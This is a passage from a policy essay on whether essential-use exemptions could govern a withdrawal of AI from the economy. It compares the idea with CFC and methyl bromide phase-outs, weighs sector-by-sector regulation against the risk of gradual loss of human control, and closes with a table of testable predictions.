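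The answer also depends on when someone applies the test. A clinic that still has enough radiologists can give up AI, so its use is not essential. If the clinic adopts AI and employs fewer radiologists, giving up AI would increase its reading workload by almost 80%, from 56 units to 100, and it could not quickly find the staff. The same use could fail the test in 2026 and pass it ten years later, with no change in the disease or the technology. Delay made the inhaler exemption easier to end, but it could make an exemption for AI permanent.

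A use with an easy substitute gives a clearer result. Suppose the same hospital uses an AI chatbot to remind patients of their appointments. Reminders are arguably necessary, since missed appointments delay treatment. But ordinary software can send them by text at little cost and without new staff. The chatbot therefore fails the second condition, and the hospital could replace it within weeks. Many everyday uses are probably like this, which makes a large first cut in AI use plausible.

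Neither result has much to do with gradual loss of control. Software that ranks mammograms gives a hospital slightly less reason to depend on radiologists, but it does not decide who governs or whom the police arrest. A strict essential-use test might forbid it and still allow AI in missile defence, where the need is greater and the substitutes are worse. The chemical industry complains that such tests ignore actual risk, and the complaint is stronger for AI because its uses differ so much in the harm they could do. Under a test that also weighed each use's effect on human control, the screening software would probably be kept and defence uses would face much closer scrutiny.

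### Whether exemptions would help or defeat a withdrawal

Narayanan and Kapoor would avoid the problem by regulating each use of AI separately, within its industry. They point to aviation, where AI has to meet existing safety standards, and to self-driving cars, where Cruise had a worse safety record than its rival Waymo, lost its licence and fell behind. Regulators can also require audits, limit an AI system's access to data and controls, and insist that people can reverse its actions. This approach does not need a list of essential uses, and it works well for harms traceable to a particular product.

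Gradual loss of control is harder to trace. Every system in a ministry could pass its own safety check while the ministry stopped needing people. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that regulation has worked less well for social media, where harm is hard to attribute to a product and governments have been slow to act. Loss of human influence looks much more like the harm from social media than like a car crash. Narayanan and Kapoor also leave military AI out of their analysis, although militaries would be among the first to claim an exemption. Their approach is a good way to govern most AI products, but it does not fully answer Kulveit and colleagues.

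Someone worried about loss of control could object from the opposite side that exemptions would protect the very dependence that matters. AI companies would keep their most powerful customers, who would have good reason to defend them. The objection is serious if exemptions are permanent and cover whole sectors, as the EU's exclusion of national security does.

However, a complete withdrawal may not be possible. Governments rarely give up what they believe their defence depends on, and those denied an exemption might refuse to take part. A rollback that covered most of the economy could preserve wages, skills and tax revenue even if the armed forces kept their AI. That seems better than a stricter treaty that governments refuse to sign, provided the exemptions expire and their holders keep enough trained people to manage without AI. Without these conditions, the critics of exemptions would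 probably be right.

### Predictions and what would refute them

The predictions below concern a government, or group of governments, that tries to withdraw AI from a large part of the economy. Each prediction is conditional, because past exemptions varied so much with the rules and the available substitutes.

| Prediction | Condition | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Defence and intelligence receive exemptions from the start | They already rely on AI | A major military power withdraws AI without exempting them |
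| Only a strict test keeps the exempt share small at first | Users must show both need and a lack of substitutes | A looser test, based on cost or market disruption, exempts less than a tenth of earlier use |
| Exemptions that expire shrink within several years | Assessors compare substitutes with work before AI, and users keep trained people | Open-ended exemptions in the same sector shrink just as fast |
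| Claims of need grow over time | AI does the work for years and nobody maintains human skills | Staff who trained with AI do as well without it as earlier staff did |
| AI use falls further than AI's influence | Exemptions favour defence, finance and government | AI's role in major decisions falls as fast as its total use |
| Giving up AI takes longer than changing supplier | The organisation has redesigned its work around AI | Similar organisations do both equally quickly |

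The prediction about defence is the most likely to hold. If the Sanders–Casar bill passed without a defence exception, it would be only a partial counterexample, because it would ban the most advanced systems rather than withdraw AI from existing uses. The prediction about a strict test rests mostly on the contrast between CFC inhalers and methyl bromide. It could easily fail if most AI use turned out to be as replaceable as the appointment chatbot, since even a loose test would then exempt little.

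The prediction about influence is the most important for anyone who fears gradual loss of control, and the hardest to check. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measures such as the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI, the amount of money it spends without supervision, and its role in courts, policymaking and security forces. Governments would need to start collecting these figures before a rollback to have a baseline for comparison.

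Researchers could test the prediction about human skills without waiting for AI to be withdrawn. Hospitals are already training doctors who use AI from the beginning. A trial lasting five or ten years, in which some of these doctors regularly worked without AI, would show whether doctors can still do the work themselves.
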